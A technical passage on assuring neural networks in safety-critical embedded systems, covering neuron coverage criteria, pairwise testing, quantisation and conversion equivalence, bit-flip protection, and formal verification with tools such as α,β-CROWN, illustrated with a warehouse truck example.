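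Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. Multisection coverage takes the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data, divides it into equal sections, and requires a test in each. Boundary coverage requires tests that push a neuron's output beyond that range. These measures are harder to satisfy, but they still treat each neuron separately.

### An MC/DC analogue for neurons

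Sun and colleagues based their measure on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. They treat a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision, and they look for two inputs that show the effect of one on the other. Whether a neuron's sum is negative takes the place of true and false. (They also allow groups of neurons, but the single-neuron version is easier to follow.) They define four criteria:

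| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes value but not sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value substantially but not sign |
| Value-value | changes value but not sign | keep their signs | changes value substantially but not sign |

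Coverage is the share of neuron pairs for which the tests contain two such inputs. Sun and colleagues let the developer define a substantial change in value. In their experiments, they required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC, and Sun and colleagues say that it shows a condition neuron independently affecting the decision neuron, but their own worked example contradicts this. In it, neuron A's sum falls from 0.4 to −1, so its output falls to zero. Neuron B rises from 0 to 2, and a third neuron outputs zero throughout. Neuron D in the next layer computes 2A − 7B plus a term for the third neuron, and falls from 0.8 to −14. Zero counts as positive, so of these three inputs to D only A changes sign, and the pair A and D is covered. But if B had stayed at zero,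 D would have fallen only to zero and kept its sign, so the change in D's sign came from B. In the truck's braking decision, a condition that stays false cannot affect the result this way, because it has no magnitude that could change.

Sun and colleagues tested the criteria on ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each at least 97 per cent accurate. Given an input and a pair of neurons, their program searched for the nearest second input that met the criterion. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7 to 100 per cent. Across the four criteria, 2.4 to 21.1 per cent of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning pairs of nearly identical images that the network labelled differently.

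The method takes a lot of computation because it compares tests in pairs. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the number of steps needed to measure sign-sign coverage is proportional to s(s − 1)m², where s is the number of tests and m the number of neurons. For 1,000 tests and 10,000 neurons, this comes to about 100 trillion steps, and the study omits the criterion from its experiments. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tool that avoids some of this computation by ignoring pairs among the initial tests. Its reported coverage therefore starts at zero, even when the engineer has supplied 100 tests, and then rises very slowly.

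### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Sun and colleagues took the adversarial examples as a sign that their criteria are useful. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, offers a different explanation. Coverage criteria divide the input space into many small regions, and the experiments found adversarial examples throughout those regions but very few natural images. If nearly every region contains an adversarial example, a search for one will succeed almost anywhere. The paper therefore attributes the faults reported in earlier studies mainly to the adversarial search. This explanation fits Sun and colleagues' method well, because their program always looked for the nearest possible second image.

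Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the question on a larger scale, generating 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two steering networks. They used two standard attack methods to change the images slightly and make the networks fail. To both attacks they added a term that spread activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer, which raised neuron coverage. They then correlated coverage with the attacks' success rate, their measure of defects found.

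Of the 64 correlations across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative, though most in either direction were weak. Both strong positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic and the networks' answers less varied. One trial started with 30 images of each digit and raised neuron coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of the images as an eight, because eights activate many neurons and the attack had pushed other digits towards them. DeepXplore and a similar tool also turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

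These results are strong evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence against measuring the coverage of a set of natural images. The added term conflicted with the attack's main goal, so it was likely to reduce the attack's success. The average success rate fell from 65 per cent without the term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

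The MC/DC analogue has been tested less, partly because it takes more computation. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tried sign-sign coverage on one image classifier, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial images, with a rank correlation of −0.54. This supplementary experiment was small and used only one attack, but a measure of test quality should not fall as the share of adversarial images rises.

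Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, also studied retraining networks on the generated tests. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that the networks did not improve in step with coverage, and that the coverage-driven tool was less effective than an attack that follows the network's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. The 2022 paper, a replication, confirms that gradient-based methods work better. It also gives coverage-driven testing some support. Retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tools had found, so the two methods may find different faults.

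### Reviews and defences from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of criteria proposed from 2017 onwards, gives the main argument in their favour, which is that testers should target neuron states that ordinary inputs rarely produce because these states are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar inputs. The argument is plausible, but some states may be rare because no real scene produces them, and tests that reach those states would use images that the truck's camera could never record.

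One newer criterion, NLC, measures how the neurons in a layer vary together instead of counting active neurons. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion because its value can depend on the order of the tests and adding a test can lower it. For example, another picture of an empty aisle may reduce the average variation, even though the earlier tests are still in the set. The review did not find this flaw in the older criteria, but it also doesn't show that those criteria find faults.

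A more modest use of neuron coverage is to inspect an existing test set, which can help even if the coverage percentage means nothing. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun et al., 2022) presents a tool that reports six kinds of coverage and describes its use on several networks, including TaxiNet, which helps to guide aircraft on the ground. For the truck, such a report might list three neurons that are active for 400 training images but for no test image. If an engineer looked at those 400 images and found that they all showed reflections on a wet floor, the test set would need images of wet floors.

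### Covering combinations of operating conditions

The engineer in this example ends up adding a condition of the warehouse to the tests. Engineers can also start from those conditions, by listing the ones that matter in the operating domain and checking which combinations the tests contain. Four conditions with three settings each give 81 combinations. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of settings appears together in at least one test, and nine tests are enough:

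| Test | Light | Person | Clothing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | standing | vest | 2 m |
| 2 | bright | crouching | grey coat | 5 m |
| 3 | bright | carrying a box | dark overalls | 8 m |
| 4 | dim | standing | grey coat | 8 m |
| 5 | dim | crouching | dark overalls | 2 m |
| 6 | dim | carrying a box | vest | 5 m |
| 7 | glare | standing | dark overalls | 5 m |
| 8 | glare | crouching | vest | 8 m |
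| 9 | glare | carrying a box | grey coat | 2 m |

There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice has nine pairs of settings, which makes 54 pairs. Each test covers six of these pairs and no pair appears in two tests, so nine tests cover all 54. The reduction in tests is larger with more conditions. Hawkins's stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations. Three of its conditions have four settings each, so pairwise coverage needs at least 16 combinations, and probably not many more.

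Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that depends on three conditions. If the truck's network fails to detect only crouching people in grey coats in dim light, all nine tests will pass, because they contain 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings and this is not one of them. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests, still a third of the full 81. Each test also needs many images, because one correct answer is weak evidence of the error rate. A later section explains how to calculate the number of images.

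The usual argument for pairwise testing, that one or two interacting conditions trigger most failures in conventional software, may not apply to neural networks. Conventional code often has an explicit branch for a condition such as low light, while a network computes its output from all the pixels together. Nobody knows in advance how many conditions must coincide before the network fails. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) also discusses DeepCT, which applies combinatorial testing to neuron states instead of the conditions around the machine, and describes its value for large networks as unproven.

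The evidence for reporting results separately for each condition is more direct. Paul and colleagues could detect their runway network's weakness at night because each image had a lighting label, and an average over all images would have hidden much of it. This is only one case, but the fault matters to an aircraft in normal use, unlike many of the adversarial examples in the coverage experiments.

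### Covering the data space

For a network with only a few numerical inputs, engineers can divide each input's range into steps and test every combination. Cofer lists this among the methods for simple systems. Three inputs with 100 steps each require a million tests, which a computer can run quickly, but six inputs require a trillion. He also suggests rounding each input during operation to a value in the training data, so that the network never receives values in between, although this reduces accuracy somewhat.

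Neither method is practical for images. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible versions, almost all of which look like random noise. Cofer therefore also lists testing based on a manifold, a much smaller space that contains the images a camera is likely to record. A program learns to describe those images with perhaps 20 numbers, and engineers then check which parts of the space their tests have reached. The result depends on how well the program has learned the space, which may not include images that were absent from the training data.

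Surprise coverage, which the 2026 review of NLC describes as a related idea, is based on how far the neurons' outputs for each test are from those that the training data produced. Engineers set a lower and an upper bound for this distance, divide the range into intervals and count how many contain a test. A good score shows that the tests range from familiar to strange, but they may not include a crouching person, because a badly blurred picture of an empty aisle could fill the same interval.

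Cofer also asks whether developers of large vision networks could measure completeness in "scenario space" instead of pixel space. They would describe scenes in a scripting language and render labelled images from the descriptions. They could then measure coverage of things that a safety engineer can discuss, such as people, racks and lamps. He presents this as an open question about training data, but the idea also applies to test data. The coverage figure would still not account for anything missing from the list of scene elements. If the truck's developers left clothing off the list, they could reach 100 per cent with every simulated person wearing a high-visibility vest.

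## Whether the deployed model still matches the trained one

Developers usually test a neural network on a workstation, in the framework used to train it, and then convert it to run on a much smaller embedded processor. The test results apply to the converted model only if it behaves like the original. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects applicants to document every transformation in this conversion and to show that none degrades the model's behaviour.

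### From the training framework to the truck's processor

| Step | What can change | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Export to an exchange file | Meaning of an operation, order of dimensions, padding at image edges | Run both versions on the same inputs and compare them layer by layer |
| Operator fusion, which merges neighbouring operations | Rounding | Check the algebra, then compare outputs |
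| Pruning, which removes weights or neurons | The function itself | Repeat all performance tests |
| Quantisation, which uses shorter numbers | Every weight and intermediate value | Bound the error, compare outputs and repeat the performance tests |
| Code generation | Order of operations, approximations of functions such as the exponential | Review the code or use a qualified generator, then compare outputs |
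| Compilation | Rounding, if the compiler combines or reorders instructions | Use strict compiler options and test the binary |
| Execution on an accelerator | Order of additions, number format | Test on the actual chip |

Most conversion errors are mundane. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a tool for formal proofs about networks, cites studies of deep-learning bugs that found wrong array shapes, mismatched preprocessing and networks left in training mode. The last error can easily occur around fusion. Many networks contain a step that subtracts a mean from a layer's sums and divides the result by a standard deviation. Both numbers come from the current batch of images during training but are fixed afterward, so a tool can fold them into the layer's weights, which changes only the rounding. If the exporter leaves the step in training mode, the truck will compute both numbers from each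 camera image, and its proposals will differ from those the developers tested.

Pruning changes the network more than rounding does. If a tool deletes 50 of a neuron's weights, each with a magnitude of up to 0.02, and no input exceeds 1 in magnitude, the neuron's sum can change by as much as 1. Developers usually retrain a pruned network to recover its accuracy, and then have to evaluate it as a new model.

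### A quantisation example

Quantisation often replaces 32-bit floating-point weights with 8-bit integers that count steps of a fixed size. This reduces the memory they need to a quarter. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes 24 steps, or 0.24. Rounding to the nearest step changes a weight by at most 0.005. For a neuron with 100 inputs, none larger than 1 in magnitude, the sum can therefore be off by at most

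100 · 0.005 · 1 = 0.5

The error reaches 0.5 only if every weight is off by the full 0.005, every input has a magnitude of 1 and all the errors shift the sum in the same direction. Normally they partly cancel. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, each has a standard deviation of 0.01/√12, or about 0.0029. The sum of 100 such errors has a standard deviation ten times as large, about 0.029, so about 95 per cent of sums would be off by less than 0.06.

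This estimate is not a guarantee, because the rounding errors stay the same once the weights are fixed. If the rounding errors average 0.0025 in magnitude, an input pattern whose signs match those of the rounding errors gives an error of 0.25 every time it occurs.

Eight bits also limit the range. With a step of 0.01, they cover weights from −1.28 to 1.27, so a weight of 1.5 becomes 1.27 and is off by 0.23. A larger step would cover 1.5 but would round all the other weights more coarsely. Developers face the same trade-off for the values passed between layers, whose range they usually estimate from sample images. If none of the samples shows glare, the range may be too narrow for the values that glare produces.

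### Changed decisions near a threshold

Requirement N1 is that the network must propose no more than 1.5 m/s in at least 99 per cent of frames where a person is near the truck's path. If the trained network proposes 1.48 m/s for one of these frames and the quantised network proposes 1.51 m/s, the quantised network fails on that frame even though the average error hardly changes.

An overall score can hide many such changes. Suppose the trained and quantised networks each pass 9,930 of 10,000 frames, but 40 frames that passed before quantisation now fail and 40 that failed now pass. Both networks score 99.3 per cent, although 80 decisions have changed. If the 40 new failures all show crouching people in dim light, the truck has become more dangerous to them. Engineers should therefore compare the two scores, count the changed decisions and look at the images affected.

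### Exact equivalence

Two versions of a network are exactly equivalent if their outputs are identical bit for bit. Valot and colleagues required this of their helicopter weight estimator. They built it in nine configurations, using two avionics processors, several compilers and both 32-bit floating-point and 16-bit integer arithmetic. Eight matched the reference on every test sample. Four of those eight used integers and were presumably compared with an integer version of the trained model, because rounding to 16 bits would have made their outputs differ from those of a floating-point one. If so, the match shows that the code reproduces the quantised model, but not how close that model is to the original.

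The ninth configuration differed because its compiler used fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a·b + c and round once instead of twice. For example, in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A fused instruction subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0088. The outputs matched when a stricter compiler option disabled these instructions.

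The deployed model matched the trained one exactly on all 2,110 test samples, so Valot and colleagues applied the average error measured on the trained model, 1.9 per cent of maximum take-off weight, to the deployed one without measuring it again. Other inputs might still cause an overflow, so they also calculated the range of every intermediate value and proved that it fits the chosen number format.

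### Approximate equivalence

Bit-for-bit equality is often impractical, especially if the developers want shorter numbers or a faster chip. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, an earlier paper from the same group, permits a difference of up to ε between the two models' outputs and derives ε from the performance requirements. The derivation is simplest for the mean absolute error (MAE):

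MAE of the deployed model ≤ MAE of the trained model + ε

An earlier version of the weight estimator had a mean absolute error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.017. The researchers calculated such a margin for eight measures. The tightest was 0.008, for R². They then compared outputs on 4,288 samples:

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
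|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

FP16 and BF16 take up the same memory, but FP16 has 11 bits of precision and BF16 has 8. The 32-bit version ran on both the avionics processor and a server, while the shorter formats ran only on the server.

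The margin of 0.008 looks too large. The formula for R² uses the trained model's bias, its average signed error, which was 0.017 in magnitude. In the worst case, the new differences add to the individual errors, which average 0.053 in magnitude. Using 0.053 instead reduces the margin to about 0.003, which makes FP16 borderline.

Engineers make these comparisons on shared test vectors, which are stored inputs paired with the trained model's outputs. They can also store every layer's output to find where the two versions begin to diverge. The inputs don't need labels, because the trained model's outputs are the reference. The truck's developers could therefore compare the versions on millions of ordinary camera frames, as well as black images, extreme sensor values and random noise.

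### Proving that the difference is bounded

Test vectors show only the largest difference found so far. A proof would show that the difference stays below ε for every input in a stated range. Calculating the two models' output ranges separately doesn't help: if both can propose anything from 0 to 5 m/s, the ranges allow a difference of 5. The proof has to follow the difference itself from layer to layer. For a neuron with weights w and inputs x in the trained model, and w′ and x′ in the deployed one, the difference between the sums is

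y′ − y = Σ wⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) + Σ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ)x′ⱼ

The first sum carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the new rounding. An activation that replaces negative sums with zero cannot enlarge the difference.

Suppose the previous layer's outputs differ by up to 0.5, as in the quantisation example. The next neuron has 32 inputs of magnitude at most 3, the magnitudes of its weights add up to 4, and each weight differs by up to 0.005. The bound is then 0.5·4 + 32·0.005·3 = 2.48. If this neuron's output is the proposed speed, a bound of 2.48 m/s is useless, although the true difference may be tiny. Dividing the input range into smaller parts tightens the bound but takes more computation.

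The semantics-preservation paper leaves a sound proof of its margin to future work. ONERA's description of a doctoral project due to start in October 2026, *Formal Verification of Quantized Neural Networks on Embedded Platforms*, suggests the problem is still open.

### Generating code that reviewers can follow

A code generator can make it easier to compare a trained model with its deployed code by keeping the relation between them simple. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that turns a description of a trained feed-forward network, one without internal memory, into C code. The code carries out the operations in the description, so a reviewer can trace each part of it to a layer. The original tool used a single processor core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) spreads the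 layers over several cores according to a schedule fixed in advance. It leaves the code for each layer unchanged and adds synchronisation so that no layer starts before its inputs arrive. Users who want to split one layer into parallel branches must alter the network beforehand and check that the altered version is equivalent to the original.

The semantics-preservation paper tested the code generators ACETONE and onnx2c on a small network that estimates aircraft loads. Over 2,000 samples on an avionics processor, the outputs of both generated programs stayed within 0.0000007 of the trained model's outputs, well within the margin of 0.015.

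Neither generator supported the helicopter weight estimator's recurrent layers, so the team rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool with its own code generator. In their later version, Valot and colleagues also replaced the network's smooth gate functions with clamps between 0 and 1, because exponentials are slow to compute and one of the smooth functions had no upper limit. This changes what the network computes, and they note that the network may need further training to meet its accuracy requirement again.

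Generators now cover more operations. emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026) reports that the company's open-source generator passes about 98 per cent of the official tests for ONNX, a widely used exchange format, roughly as many as the format's reference implementation. This is the vendor's own summary, and developers would still have to check whether their network uses an operation from the failed tests.

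### A safety profile for ONNX

ONNX describes a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication, with data flowing between them. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators. The format specifies the type of each number but not what happens when a result is too large for that type. If an 8-bit integer holds 127 and the network adds 1, one tool may wrap round to −128 and another may stay at 127, and both would be reading the file correctly. The operators' definitions also change between versions of ONNX. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties of networks, therefore leaves the operators undefined until someone supplies their meaning for a particular version.

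The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is writing a stricter profile. The French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry says in *Proposition stage IRT* (2025) that it leads the group jointly with Airbus. One member describes its method in Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. The researchers define each operator in text, mathematics and examples, then write one formal specification for the mathematics and another for the implementation. They prove that the implementation follows the mathematics and extract C code from it. Developers can use this code as a trusted reference for testing faster versions.

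The published proofs are still far from covering a camera network. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code repository for one of the papers, covers a subset of operators, including addition and the sigmoid function. Its only complete network is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models.

Valot and colleagues object that the profile's format lacks broad adoption and that its fixed algorithms rule out optimisations for particular hardware, although Valot also helped to write a paper proposing the profile. The group is trying to avoid the first problem, and Jenn (2026) says in *SONNX* that it intends to meet safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard. The second objection is weaker if developers use the proven code only as a reference, but an optimised version may then match that code only approximately.

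For accelerators, a model's description must also record how the work is divided. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) extended NNEF, another exchange format, so that engineers can trace how a trained model is distributed over parallel hardware. They implemented the result in CUDA on a Xavier platform.

### Why ED-324 leaves the final check until after integration

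The configuration with fused instructions shows why the draft of ED-324 has engineers assess the match after integration instead of item by item. The source code, compiler and processor were each correct, but together they gave outputs that differed from the trained model's.

Larger errors can arise in the same way. Suppose the truck's preprocessing code delivers each pixel as red, green and blue, as its specification requires, while the inference code expects blue, green and red. Both programs pass their own tests, but the network receives orange vests as blue ones. Engineers can find the error by feeding recorded camera frames into the complete truck computer and comparing its proposals with those of the training framework. They also have to check again whenever the platform changes. EASA requires an impact analysis after any change to the inference hardware or software, because the earlier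 approval does not carry over automatically.

### Bit flips in weights and activations

A copy that matches at release can stop matching in service. Radiation, an unstable supply voltage or a failing memory cell can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. The effect depends on the bit and the number format:

| A weight of 0.5, stored as | Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | lowest | 0.50000006 |
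| 32-bit floating point | highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | lowest | 0.51 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | highest | −0.78 |

Quantisation therefore limits how much a single bit flip can change a weight. Engineers can measure the effect on the whole network by flipping bits in a copy of the weights and rerunning the test vectors. They should flip the highest exponent bit deliberately as well as choosing bits at random, because 1,000 random flips in 32-bit weights hit that bit only about 31 times and will underestimate the worst case.

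A checksum, a short number calculated from all the stored weights, shows whether any of them has changed. Valot and colleagues have the target computer verify one at power-on, before it runs the network. This detects a damaged or incomplete file but not a bit that flips an hour later, so the truck should repeat the check during operation. If each check takes ten seconds and the camera delivers 30 frames a second, the network could make about 300 proposals with a corrupted weight.

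Error-correcting memory reacts faster. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Whenever the processor reads the data, this design can correct one flipped bit or detect two. It cannot protect a number after it moves from memory to the arithmetic unit.

Activation range checks cover some of those faults. If no neuron in a layer exceeded 12 in testing, the inference code can reject or cap any larger value. This stops a value of 10³⁷, but if a weight changes from 0.5 to −0.78, every activation may stay within its range even though the proposed speed changes. A cap can also affect a genuine but unusual image, so engineers should build the same caps into the trained model before they test it. Otherwise, the trained and deployed models will differ by design. The helicopter estimator's clamps already limit its internal values this way, although the team added them for speed and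 to prevent overflow.

The guardrail's constants need the same protection as the weights. One flipped bit can change the assumed deceleration from 3 to 6 m/s², which raises the speed limit from 4.67 to 6.07 m/s when an obstacle is 6 metres away. The truck could then approach that obstacle at its top speed of 5 m/s, although it needs about 6.2 metres to stop from that speed.

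## Evaluating the network inside its operating domain by proof and by sampling

Once engineers know that the truck's computer runs the network they trained, they still have to find out how well that network performs. A proof covers every input in a stated region, but engineers must be able to write the region and the requirement as formulas. Sampling works for any requirement that a tester can check, but it only estimates how often the network fails.

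### A property as an input region and a set of allowed outputs

Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, review proof methods for the European particle physics laboratory. They state a property of a network f by choosing a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, and then asking whether

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

Suppose a simpler version of the truck's network received only two numbers, the distance to the nearest obstacle and the current speed. X could contain every pair with a distance from 0.5 to 2 metres and a speed from 0 to 5 m/s, and Y could contain every proposed speed up to 1.5 m/s. A tester could try a million pairs, while a proof would cover every pair in X.

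For a network that processes images, X is usually a small region around one recorded image, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. Y contains the outputs that are acceptable for the original image. Researchers call this property local robustness.

This field is called neural-network verification, and its tools are called verifiers. A verifier reports a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or runs out of time. Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similarly quick check for a reported proof.

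### Bounding the output of a small network

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The truck's inference code uses the ReLU activation, which passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The network therefore computes the distance between x₁ and x₂, which cannot exceed 1. A verifier has to prove this bound without using the distance formula.

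The simplest method carries ranges through the network, as a static analyser does for the guardrail's code. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, as does the second's. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2, which is a valid bound but twice the true maximum, because the first neuron reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

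Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the first difference lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, so the second neuron outputs zero and y ≤ 1. Where x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs zero and again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so y ≤ 1 everywhere.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving the range of x₁ alone lowers the bound to 1.5, and halving both ranges, which makes four squares, lowers it to 1. The split on x₁ ≥ x₂ needed only two pieces because it followed the line where the neurons switch on and off.

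Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both neurons with their lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines preserve the relation between the two neurons, which is lost when each neuron is given a separate range. In larger networks the lines lose some precision too, so the verifier still has to split the problem into smaller cases.

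### How solvers combine bounding and splitting

Most leading verifiers follow a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Search for a counterexample, for instance by changing an input step by step in the direction that moves the output towards the limit. If the search succeeds, the property is false.
2. Compute bounds on the output over the whole region. If they lie inside Y, the property is true.
3. Otherwise, split the input region, or split on whether one neuron is active, and repeat the procedure for each piece.

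For a network of ReLU neurons, this procedure can in principle always reach an answer, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially. If the bounds leave 30 neurons undecided, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their method cuts away parts of each piece that cannot contain a violation. The paper reports that the method more than halved the running time of proofs about the stability of neural controllers.

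An alternative method encodes the whole network as an optimisation problem, with an on-off variable for each neuron. It gives exact answers for small networks. Fink and colleagues find that neither bounding nor optimisation alone can handle large networks, and that the best tools combine them.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large decision tables into 45 small networks. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores each of five turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

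In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends a standard method for linear equations and inequalities to ReLU neurons. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it cannot otherwise satisfy the constraints. They wrote ten properties for the networks, including that the system must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

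Today's tools solve these problems easily. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. A quarter of the statements that experts wrote about these networks were therefore false, though not every counterexample would endanger an aircraft, because some properties concern the ranking of the scores rather than the advisory itself.

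A system can still use a network that has only some of the required properties. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that pairs the ACAS Xu networks with a conventional safety net, which takes over wherever the properties are unproven. Suppose engineers divide the input space into 1,000 boxes and a verifier proves the properties in 950. The aircraft may then use the networks in those 950 boxes and needs conventional decision data only for the other 50. The safety net also covers any box on which the verifier runs out of time, so a weak verifier increases the memory needed but does not make the system less safe.

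A proof over a box gives a stronger guarantee than Christensen and colleagues obtained by running a network on every grid point of its table, because the proof also covers the points in between. The hybrid still depends on choosing the right properties and on the software that decides which box the aircraft is in.

### What current verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. The table gives a selection of results from 2025 for α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021:

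| Networks | Weights | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
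| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The problems in the second row are the closest to those of an ordinary embedded system. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a mechanical part will last. Some properties require that a small change in a few readings not change the estimate much. Others are monotonic, so the estimate must move in a given direction when certain readings do. Six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems.

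The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a basic method could handle. The transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so they would not be good classifiers even if every property of the remaining images were proved.

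The tool proved nothing on the traffic-sign benchmark and found 43 counterexamples. This shows that a network can score over 95 per cent on German signs and still change its answer after small alterations. It does not show how Hawkins's stop-sign detector would perform, because the benchmark used only nine images, with five sizes of change for each, and networks with weights restricted to −1 and 1 in most layers.

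*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 13 tools and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. Ninth place went to a minimal program that searched briefly for a counterexample and then computed bounds without splitting.

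The competition's specification language can now describe properties that involve two networks, or two runs of the same network. Engineers could use it to require that the outputs of a trained network and its quantised version never differ by more than ε. New ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition are of this kind.

### Neural networks in CERN's control systems

CERN is exploring neural networks for several industrial tasks, including controlling the cooling towers of its largest accelerator. The cooling-tower network imitates a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The network takes a few measurements as input, so engineers can describe regions of the input space directly.

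One property CERN researchers examined was whether the network could ever command a fan speed in a certain range. A verifier checks statements about all inputs, so they had it try to prove that the fan speed always lies outside the range. A counterexample is an input for which the network commands a speed in the range. A proof means that the network never commands those speeds, which is an unwanted gap in its behaviour.

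Writing the properties was difficult. A safety engineer begins with a risk, a control engineer turns it into a limit such as a maximum temperature of 60 °C, and a specialist in formal methods translates the limit into logic. Fink and colleagues report that these experts often misunderstand each other and have to repeat the process several times. They also note that IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not yet cover neural networks in safety functions.

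Proofs about a single output do not show what happens when the network controls a machine over time. Suppose a truck is 4 to 6 metres from a wall, and each second its network proposes a speed that covers half the remaining distance. The truck is 2 to 3 metres away after one second and 1 to 1.5 metres away after two. An analysis with plain ranges treats distance and speed as unrelated, so it combines the shortest distance, 4 metres, with the highest speed, 3 m/s, and gets a range of 1 to 4 metres after one second. After two seconds the range is −1 to 3.5 metres, which includes a collision that cannot happen.

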